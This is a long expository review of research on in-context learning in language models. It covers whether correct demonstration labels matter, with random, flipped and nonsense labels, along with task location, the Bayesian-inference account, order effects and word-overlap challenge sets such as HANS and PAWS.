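
P(text) is the same for every label. If all labels are equally likely beforehand, P(label) is the same too, and the best label is the one with the largest P(text | label). If the review has a probability of three in a billion after "It was great" and one in a billion after "It was terrible", the prediction is positive. In a few-shot prompt for channel scoring, each demonstration's label comes before its text.

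With channel scoring, the model never has to produce a label word, so its bias toward common or recent label words is less likely to decide the answer. With 16 demonstrations on SST-2, GPT-2 Large averaged 58.9% with direct scoring and 85.0% with channel scoring. The worst results over 20 runs were 50.6% and 83.1%, respectively. Adding a correction similar to contextual calibration raised the direct average only to 66.8%.

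### Results with gold and random labels

Replacing gold labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, depending on the model and scoring method. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The paper reports drops of only 0.1 to 0.9 points for MetaICL, but an appendix gives 1.9 points with channel scoring on classification, so that range does not seem to cover every comparison. The result held with both hand-written and minimal templates. It also held for different numbers of demonstrations, with drops of 0.8 to 1.6 points except in classification with four demonstrations, where Min and colleagues attributed a 4.4-point drop to noise.

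Some of the small drops mean little because the models could not do the tasks even with gold labels. With direct scoring, GPT-2, GPT-J and the 6.7B fairseq model were not significantly better than guessing on many of the classification datasets. The 13B fairseq model with channel scoring did better with no demonstrations than with correctly labelled ones. Min and colleagues acknowledge this and give these set-ups less weight, but that leaves fewer than 12 informative cases in classification.

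The multiple-choice result is also less surprising than it looks. In sentiment analysis, a model could learn a rule from correct labels and apply it to the next review. In multiple choice, the question in one demonstration is what creates a valley, and the next might be what blocks sunshine. Knowing that the answer to the first is "water" doesn't help with the second, so replacing it with "feet" removes little useful information.

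The tests with all labels wrong are more convincing. In multiple choice, GPT-J kept 97% of the improvement from demonstrations. MetaICL kept 100% in multiple choice and 92% in classification. Three of the five classification datasets in this test had two classes, so every demonstration in those datasets had the opposite label, yet this had little effect on MetaICL. GPT-J's classification score, with channel scoring, fell by nearly 10 points but was still significantly better than with no demonstrations.

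The averages also hide differences between datasets. With random labels, GPT-J lost nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial news sentences labelled positive, neutral or negative, and its performance also fell clearly on some hate speech datasets. Perhaps the boundary between neutral and positive financial news, or between rude and hateful posts, is partly a convention of the annotators. A model could not learn such a convention from pretraining and would have to pick it up from the examples.

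The distribution of the random labels also mattered a little. Min and colleagues normally drew each class equally often, but in a variant they drew labels in the same proportions as in the real data. With channel scoring, this reduced GPT-J's drop in performance from 5.0 to 3.5 points. Part of the drop therefore came from a distorted label balance, which Zhao and colleagues had already shown to affect GPT-3.

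*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) disputed whether the insensitivity to labels that Min et al. found was consistent across settings, and *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reopened the question for larger models.

### What the demonstrations contributed

If correct labels contributed so little, something else in the demonstrations must have produced the improvement. Min and colleagues changed the other parts one at a time, on five classification and four multiple-choice datasets. The table illustrates each change with the financial news data. The drops in performance from the first two changes are relative to demonstrations with random labels, which keep everything except the correct pairing of inputs and labels.

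| Change | Example of a demonstration | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Text from an unrelated news collection | "Colour-printed lithograph. Very good condition." labelled "neutral" | Loss of 3 to 16 points, except for MetaICL with direct scoring |
| Random English words as labels | "Panostaja did not disclose the purchase price." labelled "wave" | Loss of 5 to 16 points with direct scoring, 0 to 2 with channel scoring |
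| Text without labels | The financial sentences alone | About as good as no demonstrations, or worse |
| Labels without text | A list of labels alone | About as good as no demonstrations, or worse |

For the first change, Min and colleagues picked sentences of about the same length as the test input, so length does not explain the drop in performance. With these demonstrations, GPT-J with direct scoring did worse on multiple choice than it did with none. Min and colleagues suggest that demonstrations containing the same kind of text as the test input bring the task closer to pretraining, where the preceding text was nearly always related to what came next.

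The second change hurt direct scoring and barely affected channel scoring. In direct scoring the model has to generate a label, so it helps if the demonstrations show which labels are possible. In channel scoring the model is given the label and has to generate the text, so the kind of text in the demonstrations matters more.

The last two changes remove the format, which pairs each text with a label. Keeping this pairing preserved most of the benefit even when either the texts or the labels were unrelated to the task. With direct scoring, MetaICL kept 95% of its improvement in classification and 82% in multiple choice when unrelated sentences were paired with the task's real labels. With channel scoring, MetaICL and GPT-J kept between 75% and 87% when real inputs were paired with random words. A sequence of pairs probably leads the model to complete the last one in the same format, whatever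 the pairs contain.

In another variant, every demonstration used the test input as its text, each time with a random label. Although the text was of the right kind, this did significantly worse than most other prompts with demonstrations. Min and colleagues think the model may have treated the repeated text as part of the separator between examples, which would mean that the variant accidentally broke the format.

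MetaICL showed all these patterns more strongly than the other models. Training it to learn from demonstrations seems to have taught it to use their simplest features, such as the format and the set of labels, and to ignore the pairing of texts with labels. Min and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, because they think the pairing is probably harder to use. The pairing may also have been of little use during training, since a model can predict the last label without it if the texts and label words already reveal the task.

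Someone with unlabelled texts and a list of possible labels can therefore attach the labels at random and get nearly the accuracy of a correctly labelled prompt. Min and colleagues conclude that zero-shot baselines were too low. But in their reply to reviewers, they warned that in-context learning could be risky on problems unlike anything in the pretraining data, and suggested that people with such problems may want to collect labels and fine-tune.

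### Task location

Min and colleagues argue that the model already knows the task. It has learned from ordinary text that praise goes with the word "positive", and the demonstrations mainly signal that this knowledge is needed. Their models did not learn new tasks from the prompt if learning means picking up the relation between inputs and labels from the examples, but they did if learning also includes adapting to the kind of text, the labels and the format.

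Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that examples in a GPT-3 prompt mainly help the model find the right task among those it has already learned, which they called "task location". They tested translation from French to English because a few sentence pairs can't teach French, so the vocabulary and grammar must come from pretraining.

They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference translation. On a GPT-3 model with about 13 billion weights, a bare prompt with "French:", the sentence and "English:" scored 33.3 with no examples. Their rerun of the GPT-3 paper's format scored 27.9 with ten examples. Adding one example to the bare prompt lowered its score to 27.6, because the model sometimes treated the example as part of a continuing story. With ten examples, the bare prompt scored 33.4,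 almost the same as with none.

The evidence only weakly supports the claim. On a model about half the size, the prompt without examples scored 23.5 and the prompt with ten examples scored 25.1, so the examples helped slightly. Brown and colleagues had reported 38.3 for the larger model with 64 examples, but Reynolds and McDonell could not repeat that test because of limits on OpenAI's service. Reynolds and McDonell also tested only this one task in detail, and learning it from the examples was close to impossible.

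Min and colleagues accept the idea of task location but not the conclusion that demonstrations are unnecessary. They regard demonstrations as the easiest and least ambiguous way to tell a model which task to do. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023), Pan, Gao and colleagues separated "task recognition", which works even with random labels, from "task learning", which requires correct input-label pairs. They found that only task learning improved with larger models and more demonstrations.

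A model could locate the task and still rely on shortcuts. If it recognised an NLI prompt and then applied a word-overlap rule, random labels would affect it just as little. Detecting such a shortcut requires a challenge set such as HANS.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) had already proposed a theory of how a model could locate a task. The theory assumes that each document in the pretraining data has a hidden "concept", which determines what kind of text follows what. In a short biography, for example, a name usually leads to a nationality and then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the preceding text.

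The same inference would work on a prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", a model that infers the relation between names and nationalities will continue with "Polish". Formally, the model's prediction averages over all the concepts it knows, weighted by how well each one fits the prompt:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

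If the prompt makes one concept far more probable than the rest, that concept almost entirely determines the integral. The model then acts as if it had learned the task, although it has only selected it.

A simple case with invented numbers shows why random labels might do little harm. Suppose that the model considers two concepts, film reviews with their sentiment and some other kind of text, and finds them equally likely at first. Each demonstration's text, format and label words together are ten times as likely under the sentiment concept. Under that concept a review has the right label 90% of the time, while under the other the label is a coin toss. A right label therefore multiplies the odds in favour of sentiment by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and a wrong one multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. After four demonstrations, the odds in favour of sentiment are:

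- With four right labels: 10⁴ × 1.8⁴ ≈ 105,000 to 1.
- With two right and two wrong: 10⁴ × 1.8² × 0.2² ≈ 1,300 to 1.
- With four wrong: 10⁴ × 0.2⁴ = 16 to 1.

The wrong labels are evidence against the sentiment concept, but the rest of the prompt outweighs them. Xie and Min make this argument in general terms in a post for the Stanford AI Lab blog. Randomizing the labels removes one source of evidence and adds some noise, but the text, the label space and the format still identify the concept. The balance of evidence would be different if the model also knew a concept with reversed labels, since four wrong labels would fit that concept perfectly.

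Xie and colleagues also proved that this kind of inference can work even though prompts are unnatural text. An ordinary biography would not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and such jumps add noise. Their theorem applies to documents generated by hidden Markov models, which produce text by moving between hidden states with fixed probabilities. If the evidence inside each demonstration outweighs the noise from the jump before it, the odds of every wrong concept against the right one shrink exponentially with the number of demonstrations. As that number approaches infinity, the model's prediction becomes the best possible one. Longer demonstrations help because they contain more evidence, including evidence in the inputs.

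The theory assumes a model that has fitted its training data perfectly, so Xie and colleagues checked it on small models trained on artificial text. Their dataset, GINC, has 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens generated from five concepts. The models did learn in context, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations. With 64 demonstrations and a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a Transformer with 4 layers reached 60.2% and one with 16 layers 84.7%. (Transformers are the type of network behind GPT-3.)

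In-context learning failed when the training documents all came from one concept, when the transitions between tokens were random, and when the prompts used concepts absent from the training data. The artificial models also reproduced GPT-3's sensitivity to order, with differences of 10 to 40 points between orders of the same four demonstrations.

GINC shows that training on text with hidden concepts is enough to produce in-context learning, but it doesn't show that GPT-3 works this way. GPT-3's results also seem to contradict the prediction that a model will fail on new concepts. Xie and Min's post cites a test by Frieda Rong in which GPT-3 learned almost perfectly to label sports as animals and vegetables as sports, a mapping that is unlikely to have appeared in its pretraining data. Correct labels mattered there because the model could only have got the mapping from the examples. Xie and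 Min reply that a concept might combine several parts, such as a familiar relation plus a swapping of labels, and that a model could put known parts together in new ways. That may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any new task is a new combination of old parts if the parts are small enough.

### Identical and nonsense labels in newer models

Random labels still do little harm to the performance of some newer models, at least small ones. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports replicating the result and then tests labels that are all the same. It used six base models (models without instruction tuning) from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, with up to 8 billion parameters. In the main task, each prompt contained eight descriptions of animals, and the model classified the next animal as a dog or a cat.

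Qwen3-8B got none of the dogs right when all eight demonstrations had the label "cat", 42% when seven had "cat" and one had "dog", and 86% when the labels were balanced. The figures cover only dogs because a model that always answers "cat" gets every cat right. The failure with eight "cat" labels is an extreme form of majority label bias, and the results fit Reif and Schwartz's finding that an uneven mix of labels matters mainly when at least seven of eight are the same. Random labels avoid the problem because 16 labels drawn from two classes are almost never all the same.

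Liu also used nonsense labels, chosen from five made-up or irrelevant words such as "foo" and "vex". The four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu concludes that models treat the labels they have seen as the full list of possible answers. According to Liu, this is inconsistent with Xie and colleagues' theory, because a Bayesian reasoner should treat varied nonsense as uninformative.

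The first conclusion agrees with Min and colleagues' finding that the label space matters with direct scoring. The second doesn't follow, because a Bayesian reasoner who has seen eight descriptions, each followed by one of five odd words, should expect one of those words after the ninth too. The low probability of "dog" also doesn't show whether the model ranked it above "cat", and that ranking decides the answer in most few-shot classification.

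### Corrupted reasoning and longer answers

Min and colleagues studied only tasks with a short list of possible answers. They guessed that correct outputs might be equally unnecessary when a model writes longer text, but did not test this. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) tested a similar idea in *Text and Patterns*, using demonstrations that include written reasoning before the answer. They corrupted one element of the reasoning at a time and measured how many new problems the model solved.

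The main model was PaLM-62B, a Google model with 62 billion weights. The four tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), working out dates, sorting numbers, and judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line." The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Reasoning in the demonstrations | Mathematics | Dates | Sorting | Sport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
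| None | 10.1 | 31.6 | 46.0 | 71.1 |
| Correct | 27.4 | 45.2 | 60.6 | 93.7 |
| With placeholders for numbers, dates or activities | 25.7 | 37.4 | 61.8 | 92.1 |
| With false steps | 24.4 | 44.8 | 64.8 | 46.0 |

False steps such as "5 + 3 = 7" in the prompt barely affected performance on three of the tasks. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh conclude that the reasoning in the prompt mainly shows the model what kind of text to produce, and that the model does the arithmetic itself. The model solved 21.5% of the mathematics problems when the equations were removed and the sentences kept. It solved 10.0% with the equations alone, no better than with no reasoning.

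Sport is a large exception. The correct reasoning names the player's sport, names the sport the activity belongs to, and answers "yes" if they match. When Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh replaced the activity's sport with a wrong one, the score fell to 46.0%, slightly below chance and far below the roughly 71% scored with no reasoning. A model that ignored the false steps would have stayed near 71%, so the model evidently learned something harmful from the demonstrations. A false fact about sport breaks the link between the reasoning and the answer, whereas an arithmetic mistake leaves the method of solving the problem intact.

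In a later version of their paper, Min and colleagues discuss this work and point out that reasoning taken from a different example lowered performance significantly. The mathematics scores were also low throughout, and a model that solves about a quarter of the problems may have too little skill for errors in the prompt to disrupt.

*When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) gives clearer evidence about longer outputs. It shuffled the labels among the demonstrations given to two audio-input models, Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal. The models still answered in the right format on all the core tasks and recognised the emotion in a speaker's voice about as well as before, but their transcription of speech became noticeably worse. Emotion recognition has a short list of possible labels, as in Min and colleagues' classification tasks. A transcript has to match its recording word for word, so shuffling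 pairs each recording with the wrong words.

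## When correct labels did matter: re-analysis, flipped labels and larger models

Min and colleagues found that random labels lowered performance only slightly on average. Three months later, in May 2022, *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* reported much larger drops on individual datasets. On a hate speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy with correct labels was up to 80 points higher than with entirely wrong ones.

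### Objections to the averages

The paper mainly argues that averaging over datasets in the earlier experiment hides those where labels matter a great deal, and that the result depends on the choice of settings. Random labels did little harm with channel scoring, macro-F1 and the five datasets that Min and colleagues had used for their closer tests, but a lot with direct scoring, accuracy and 17 datasets. This comparison changes three things at once, so it doesn't show which one caused the difference.

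The two papers differ more in emphasis than in results. Min and colleagues had also used direct scoring and reported large losses on a few datasets.

The researchers also objected that readers had to judge by eye whether a model was sensitive to labels, so they proposed two measures. They tested GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights, with 16 demonstrations, of which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% had correct labels. The first measure, label-correctness sensitivity, is the slope b of a straight line fitted to the results:

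accuracy = a + b × (percentage of correct labels)

The average slope was 0.309, so accuracy fell by that many points for each percentage point of labels made wrong, or about 15 points when half were wrong. The slope for individual datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815 for hate speech.

The ground-truth label effect ratio (GLER) is the share of the benefit from demonstrations that depends on their labels being correct:

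GLER = (gold − random) / (gold − none)

The terms are the model's accuracies with gold labels, with random labels and with no demonstrations. If these are 80, 75 and 60, the ratio is (80 − 75) / (80 − 60) = 0.25, so demonstrations with random labels keep three quarters of the benefit of those with gold labels. If the model scored 74 without demonstrations, the ratio would be 0.83, because gold-labeled demonstrations would add only six points and random labels would lose five of them.

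The paper limits GLER to values between 0 and 1, which can obscure how much correct labels matter. On SST-2, the ratio is 0.24 for GPT-NeoX. For GPT-J it would be about 2.5, because the model did far worse with random labels than with no demonstrations, but the limit reduces it to 1. On hate speech, GPT-J did better with no demonstrations (89.5%) than with correctly labelled ones (80.5%), so the ratio is negative and counts as 0, even though the model scored 16.5 points lower with random labels than with correct ones.

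Low sensitivity often meant that the model could not do the task. On most datasets with slopes below 0.1, the model barely beat guessing. For example, when judging whether two medical questions meant the same thing, GPT-J scored 50.9% with correct labels and 50.4% with random ones.

Channel scoring, contextual calibration and more detailed templates all lowered sensitivity, while adding demonstrations raised it. Across five models, sensitivity generally rose with size up to GPT-J's 6 billion parameters and then levelled off, although accuracy with correct labels kept improving. The researchers consider low sensitivity useful when accuracy is good, because extra demonstrations written by a model may have wrong labels.

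### Wrong labels or a different balance of labels?

Making labels wrong can also change how often each label word appears in the prompt. A test in the appendix of *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* avoids this by shuffling the correct labels among the 16 demonstrations, which breaks the pairing of texts and labels but keeps the number of each label the same. The table gives accuracy in percent. The GPT-NeoX column averages the paper's results for all 17 datasets.

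| Labels in the demonstrations | GPT-NeoX, 17 datasets | GPT-J, SST-2 | GPT-J, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 43.4 | 75.5 | 89.5 |
| Correct | 63.2 | 90.3 | 80.5 |
| Shuffled | 55.9 | 64.0 | 87.7 |
| Random | 47.4 | 53.6 | 64.0 |
| All wrong | 34.2 | 49.4 | 14.0 |

The hate speech result, the paper's most striking example, mostly reflects label balance. Nearly 90% of the test texts belong to one class, and GPT-J's score without demonstrations exactly matches what it would get by always choosing that class. Correctly labeled demonstrations also come mostly from that class, so when all their labels are wrong, its label word almost disappears from the prompt, and a model with majority label bias will stop choosing it. Shuffling the labels did not lower the score. In the full results, the gap between correct and wrong labels is 66.5 points, not the 80 given in the introduction.

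Across the 17 datasets, GPT-NeoX lost 15.7 points with random labels but only 7.2 with shuffled ones. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the role of label balance, because shuffling leaves many labels correct when one class dominates. If 14 of 16 demonstrations belong to one class, on average 12.5 still have the right label after shuffling.

Label balance cannot explain everything. On SST-2, where the classes are balanced, GPT-J lost 26 points when the researchers shuffled the labels, and scored lower than it did with no demonstrations. The researchers also reran the datasets with uneven classes using balanced demonstrations. The slopes fell but were still 0.189 for GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J. The pairing of texts and labels therefore did affect these models' performance, though less than the headline figures imply.

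### Flipped labels

Random labels are a weak test of whether a model learns from the pairing of inputs and labels, because they give it nothing to learn. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, published by researchers at Google, Stanford and Brown in March 2023, used flipped labels, a harder test that Min and colleagues had tried on a few datasets. In a sentiment prompt, for example, every favourable review is labelled "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive". The researchers used 16 demonstrations per class and scored answers against the correct labels.

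With two classes, accuracy in this test distinguishes three behaviours. A model that ignores the pairing and relies on its semantic prior (what it already associates with the words "positive" and "negative") stays as accurate as before. If the conflict merely confuses the model, accuracy falls to about 50%. Accuracy far below 50% means the model can tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones but consistently gives the wrong label, a rule it can only have got from the demonstrations. A model with 80% accuracy that follows the flipped rule perfectly will score 20%.

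The average accuracy of text-davinci-002 across the tasks fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped labels. Reversing every prediction would have given about 10%, so the model followed the demonstrations on most inputs but not all. The original GPT-3 models, including the 175-billion-parameter model, fell to about chance but never clearly below it. Smaller models in the other families usually stayed at or above chance.

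The researchers conclude that the ability to override a semantic prior appears with scale. The best evidence comes from Google's PaLM models, which had the same training and differed only in size. The largest, with 540 billion parameters, did better than the smaller ones when the labels were correct, and PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31% when they were flipped.

The evidence from OpenAI's models is weaker because the sizes of the newer ones were not public. The researchers also counted the 175B GPT-3 as a "small" model because it behaved like one, which makes the claim about size partly circular. A difference in training could explain why text-davinci-002 followed flipped labels and GPT-3 did not.

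Instruction tuning made the PaLM models less likely to follow flipped labels. None of the instruction-tuned versions, called Flan-PaLM, fell below chance, even with every label flipped. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning strengthens semantic priors because it uses labels with their ordinary meanings. But text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned and still followed flipped labels.

In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024), Shi, Wei and colleagues repeated the test on Llama models with 3 to 70 billion weights. They again found that small models' accuracy stayed flat as more labels were flipped, while large models' accuracy fell. The effect was at least as strong in base models as in chat models.

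They interpret it less favourably, however. In a simplified mathematical model of in-context learning, they prove that a small network keeps only the most important features of the input, while a larger one also picks up less important ones and therefore more noise. On this view, large models are more easily distracted. Whether following flipped labels counts as learning or as a lack of robustness depends on whether the user is deliberately using words in an unusual way or the annotators made mistakes.

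### Labels with no relevant meaning

The flipped-label study also tested labels that have nothing to do with the task, such as "foo" for negative and "bar" for positive. With no prior about these labels to help or mislead it, the model can succeed only by learning which texts go with which word.

Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones when "foo" and "bar" replaced ordinary labels. On RTE, the two smaller versions of Codex, OpenAI's code models, were near chance with these labels, while the largest scored over 80%. Among the PaLM models, only the 540-billion-parameter version beat chance on RTE, though smaller ones did so on easier tasks such as SST-2.

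The same models usually did better with "foo" and "bar" than at following flipped labels. The gap was largest for text-curie-001, a mid-sized OpenAI model, which scored 74 points lower on SST-2 with flipped labels than with "foo" and "bar". It could learn a new name for favourable reviews but not to call them "negative". This suggests that many models that fail the flipped-label test can learn from how examples are paired with labels, but what the label words already mean to them outweighs what they learn.

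Instruction tuning helped, however, when the labels were "foo" and "bar", with Flan-PaLM 8B beating PaLM 8B by 9.6 points. The training seems to have made the models better at learning new label meanings but less likely to let them override a word's ordinary meaning.

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* had already found signs of this in smaller models. On eight datasets, replacing the labels with letters, numbers or random words but keeping the input-label pairing gave better results than assigning the ordinary labels at random. Even these models learned something from the pairing when the labels gave no hint about the task.

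A test with numbers went further by removing ordinary language from the inputs as well. Each input was a list of 16 random integers, labelled according to whether a hidden weighted sum was above a threshold. With 16 demonstrations of each class, the largest Codex model beat chance by 19 points and the smaller ones by at most 9. It seems unlikely that a model could do this by recognising a familiar task.

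### Effects that accuracy misses

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, argued that accuracy is too coarse a measure for these experiments. They tested Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models on nine datasets, with every number of demonstrations from zero to as many as fit in the context window. Besides accuracy, they measured the average log probability that a model assigned to the correct label.

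On SST-2, random labels visibly lowered accuracy only for the largest base Falcon model, but they lowered the log probability of the correct label for all the base Falcon models. For Llama-2-70B on the same dataset, this log probability fell by 0.51. If the logarithms are natural, that multiplies the probability by e^−0.51, or about 0.6, so a probability of 0.90 would become 0.54. The model would still predict the correct label, so accuracy would not change, but it would be much less certain.

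Kossen and colleagues found such losses in almost every case where the model could do the task. They give several reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little effect. Min and colleagues measured only predictions, and their main tests always used 16 demonstrations, although the harm from random labels grows with the number of demonstrations. They also tested only one model with more than 20 billion weights.

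Kossen and colleagues tested whether models could learn something they could not have seen in pretraining. They gave the models private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked who wrote each one. All but one of the models beat chance, and larger Llama 2 models did better. This is direct evidence against the claim that in-context learning only recognises familiar tasks. The models may have had a general idea of how to identify authors, but they could have learned these two people's habits only from the prompt.

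When the labels were flipped, models learned the new rule well enough to beat guessing. Even some with only 7 billion weights did so, which contradicts the Google team's claim that small models don't change their predictions. But the models were less certain than with ordinary labels, even when the prompt was full. Telling them that the labels were flipped helped at first but stopped helping as the number of demonstrations grew. Kossen and colleagues conclude that in-context learning cannot fully overcome preferences from pretraining, at least in the models they tested. None of those had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, as chat models commonly are.

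### Demonstrations that resemble the question

Labels also matter more when the demonstrations resemble the text to be classified. Experimenters in 2022 usually picked demonstrations at random, but many systems now search a collection for the most similar ones. Margatina, Schick and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, found that choosing similar demonstrations raised accuracy considerably in GPT and OPT models with up to 30 billion weights. They hoped to keep this gain without labeling any data, but random labels sharply lowered accuracy on almost all the datasets they tested (RTE was one exception).

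Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, suggest why correct labels sometimes matter. In an extreme test, they included the question itself, with a wrong label, among six demonstrations. The models then did worse than with no similar demonstration, even on tasks they knew. Smaller models tended to copy the wrong label, while larger ones were more likely to rely on what they already knew. When the models did not recognise the task, they copied the similar example's label, so their accuracy depended on whether that label was right. With no similar example, they tended to repeat the first demonstration's label.

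This fits Min and colleagues' results. If a prompt contains 16 randomly chosen film reviews, none of them is likely to closely resemble the review being classified, so little in the prompt leads the model to copy a particular label. It can instead use what it learned about sentiment in training.

### Flipped labels in newer models

Small models still have difficulty with flipped labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks. With eight demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5% on SST-2 when the labels were correct and 47.4%, about chance, when they were flipped. GPT-3 also scored about chance with flipped labels in 2023. The prompt also included an instruction to classify the sentiment of the review, which contradicted the flipped demonstrations and made the test harder than one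 with demonstrations alone.

The paper's main result is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for every model, but the rate is zero by definition. A prediction counts as an override only if it matches both the true label and the flipped label, which are always different. The accuracies are more informative, and they were still falling as demonstrations were added. On sentiment, flipped labels lowered the model's accuracy by 5 to 10 points with one demonstration and by more than 40 with eight, so longer prompts might have pushed it below chance.

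In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) tested models with about a billion weights, including versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, on classification datasets adapted from Min and colleagues. They found that performance varied considerably with the share of correct labels, and that more demonstrations helped only when most labels were right. They also report that all their models learned flipped rules, but the evidence for this is weak. They scored predictions against the flipped labels and compared the results with a prompt containing no demonstrations. Without demonstrations, a model that can already do the ordinary task will score below chance against flipped labels, so demonstrations that only made its answers more random would still raise its score.

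Other recent tests suggest that models can learn such rules but need many examples. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model needed many more demonstrations to follow flipped labels for financial news than to adopt a persona. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues gave models the unfamiliar task of working out the parity at each position in a string of 20 binary digits. Gemini 1.5 Pro got about 20% of the strings entirely right with 100 demonstrations, while Gemma 2 27B struggled to reach 2% even with 300. Fine-tuning on about 100 examples raised Gemma's score to 100%.

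Bornschein and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma 2 on a yes-or-no reasoning task with flipped answers. Stating in the prompt that the answers were flipped raised accuracy considerably. Telling a model that labels are used in an unusual way is therefore a sensible first step, though Kossen and colleagues' results suggest that it won't always be enough.

None of these flipped-label tests used the largest commercial models of 2026. The closest evidence for those models is that GPT-6.1-Terra succeeded on the graph with nodes named after fruit, which it could have learned only from the prompt. But that test did not require the model to override the usual meaning of a label such as "positive".

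### How order can matter when labels do not

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* points out an apparent contradiction. Reordering the same demonstrations can take a model from over 90% accuracy to chance, which implies that the model depends heavily on them. Yet wrong labels hardly affected the performance of the models that Min and colleagues tested.

These results are compatible because a model can respond to which label words appear in a prompt, how often and in what positions, without using which text each label belongs to. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) makes a similar distinction between the bias that a prompt creates towards some labels and the association between texts and labels that the demonstrations are meant to teach.

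A simplified formula shows how this works. Suppose that the log-odds of "positive" for a review x are the sum of three parts:

log-odds(x) = k(x) + b + d(x)

Here k(x) is the model's prior knowledge about the review, b is the bias from the sequence of label words, and d(x) is what the model has learned from the pairing. The bias is the same for every review. Let k be +1 for favourable reviews and −1 for unfavourable ones. For a small model that learns nothing from the pairing, d is 0.

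- If the labels run positive, positive, negative, negative and b is 0, the model gets every review right.
- If the same demonstrations end with the two positive ones and recency bias raises b to 1.5, unfavourable reviews score −1 + 1.5 = 0.5. The model calls every review positive, and accuracy falls to 50%.
- If the label words stay in their original places but the reviews trade labels, b is still 0 and d is still 0. The model gets every review right, although the labels are now wrong.

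The same formula covers models that do learn from the pairing. With flipped labels, d has the opposite sign to k. If d is −1 for favourable reviews and +1 for unfavourable ones, it cancels the model's knowledge and accuracy falls to chance, as it did with GPT-3 175B. If d is twice as large, every prediction is reversed, which is close to what happened with text-davinci-002.

The two experiments also measured different things. Lu and colleagues compared individual prompts, while Min and colleagues compared averages over several random draws of demonstrations. The sequence of label words varies between draws when labels are random, and also when correctly labelled demonstrations are in random order. If both sets of prompts include some sequences that happen to work well and some that work badly, their averages can be close even though single prompts differ by tens of points.

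The sequence of label words cannot fully explain order effects, because Lu and colleagues found no pattern of labels that worked well across models. The demonstrations' texts and their sequence probably matter too. Order can also change what a model learns from the pairing of texts with labels. Kossen and colleagues tested this by giving models equal numbers of demonstrations with ordinary and flipped labels, with the ordinary ones first, the flipped ones first, or the two alternating. A model that weighed all the demonstrations equally would have made the same predictions each time, but the models favoured whichever rule came last.

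Recency therefore affects both the bias towards particular label words and the rule that a model takes from its examples. Reordering the examples in a prompt changes both at once, but an experimenter can separate them by keeping the sequence of label words fixed and changing only which text each label is paired with.

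## Prompted against fine-tuned models on tests for the word-overlap shortcut

HANS and PAWS test whether a model judges a pair of sentences by their meaning or by the words they share, because many of their pairs share nearly all their words but differ in meaning. In September 2021, Utama and colleagues used them to test one model, first with a zero-shot prompt and then after fine-tuning on increasing numbers of examples. In October 2022, *Prompting GPT-3 to Be Reliable* (Si, Gan and colleagues) compared a prompted GPT-3 model with smaller fine-tuned ones. Prompting did better in both studies, but the models compared in the second also differed in size and training.

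### From a zero-shot prompt to 512 examples per class

RoBERTa-large fills in blanks, so Utama and colleagues put a blank between the two sentences, as in "The managers near the scientist resigned? ___, the scientist resigned." They compared the probabilities of "Yes", "Maybe" and "No", which stood for entailment, neutral and contradiction. HANS only separates entailment from non-entailment, so for HANS they added the probabilities of "Maybe" and "No". They tested the model before any fine-tuning, and again after fine-tuning it with the same template on 16 to 512 examples per class. They drew five training sets of each size and reported the median result.

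They did this for three datasets, each with its own challenge set: MNLI with HANS, the Quora questions with PAWS, and SNLI with the Scramble Test. The Scramble Test includes pairs such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man" and "The man is more cheerful than the woman". The table gives accuracy in percent, except for Quora and PAWS, where it gives F1. This score combines the share of predicted paraphrases that are correct with the share of real paraphrases that the model finds.

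| RoBERTa-large | MNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS | SNLI | Scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | 51.1 | 62.6 | 35.4 | 51.8 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning, 512 per class | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 | 88.1 | 50.1 |
| The same, with a penalty on changing the weights | 82.7 | 60.2 | 81.5 | 37.1 | 87.6 | 55.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, 512 per class | 81.4 | 52.6 | 80.9 | 26.8 | 86.5 | 49.8 |

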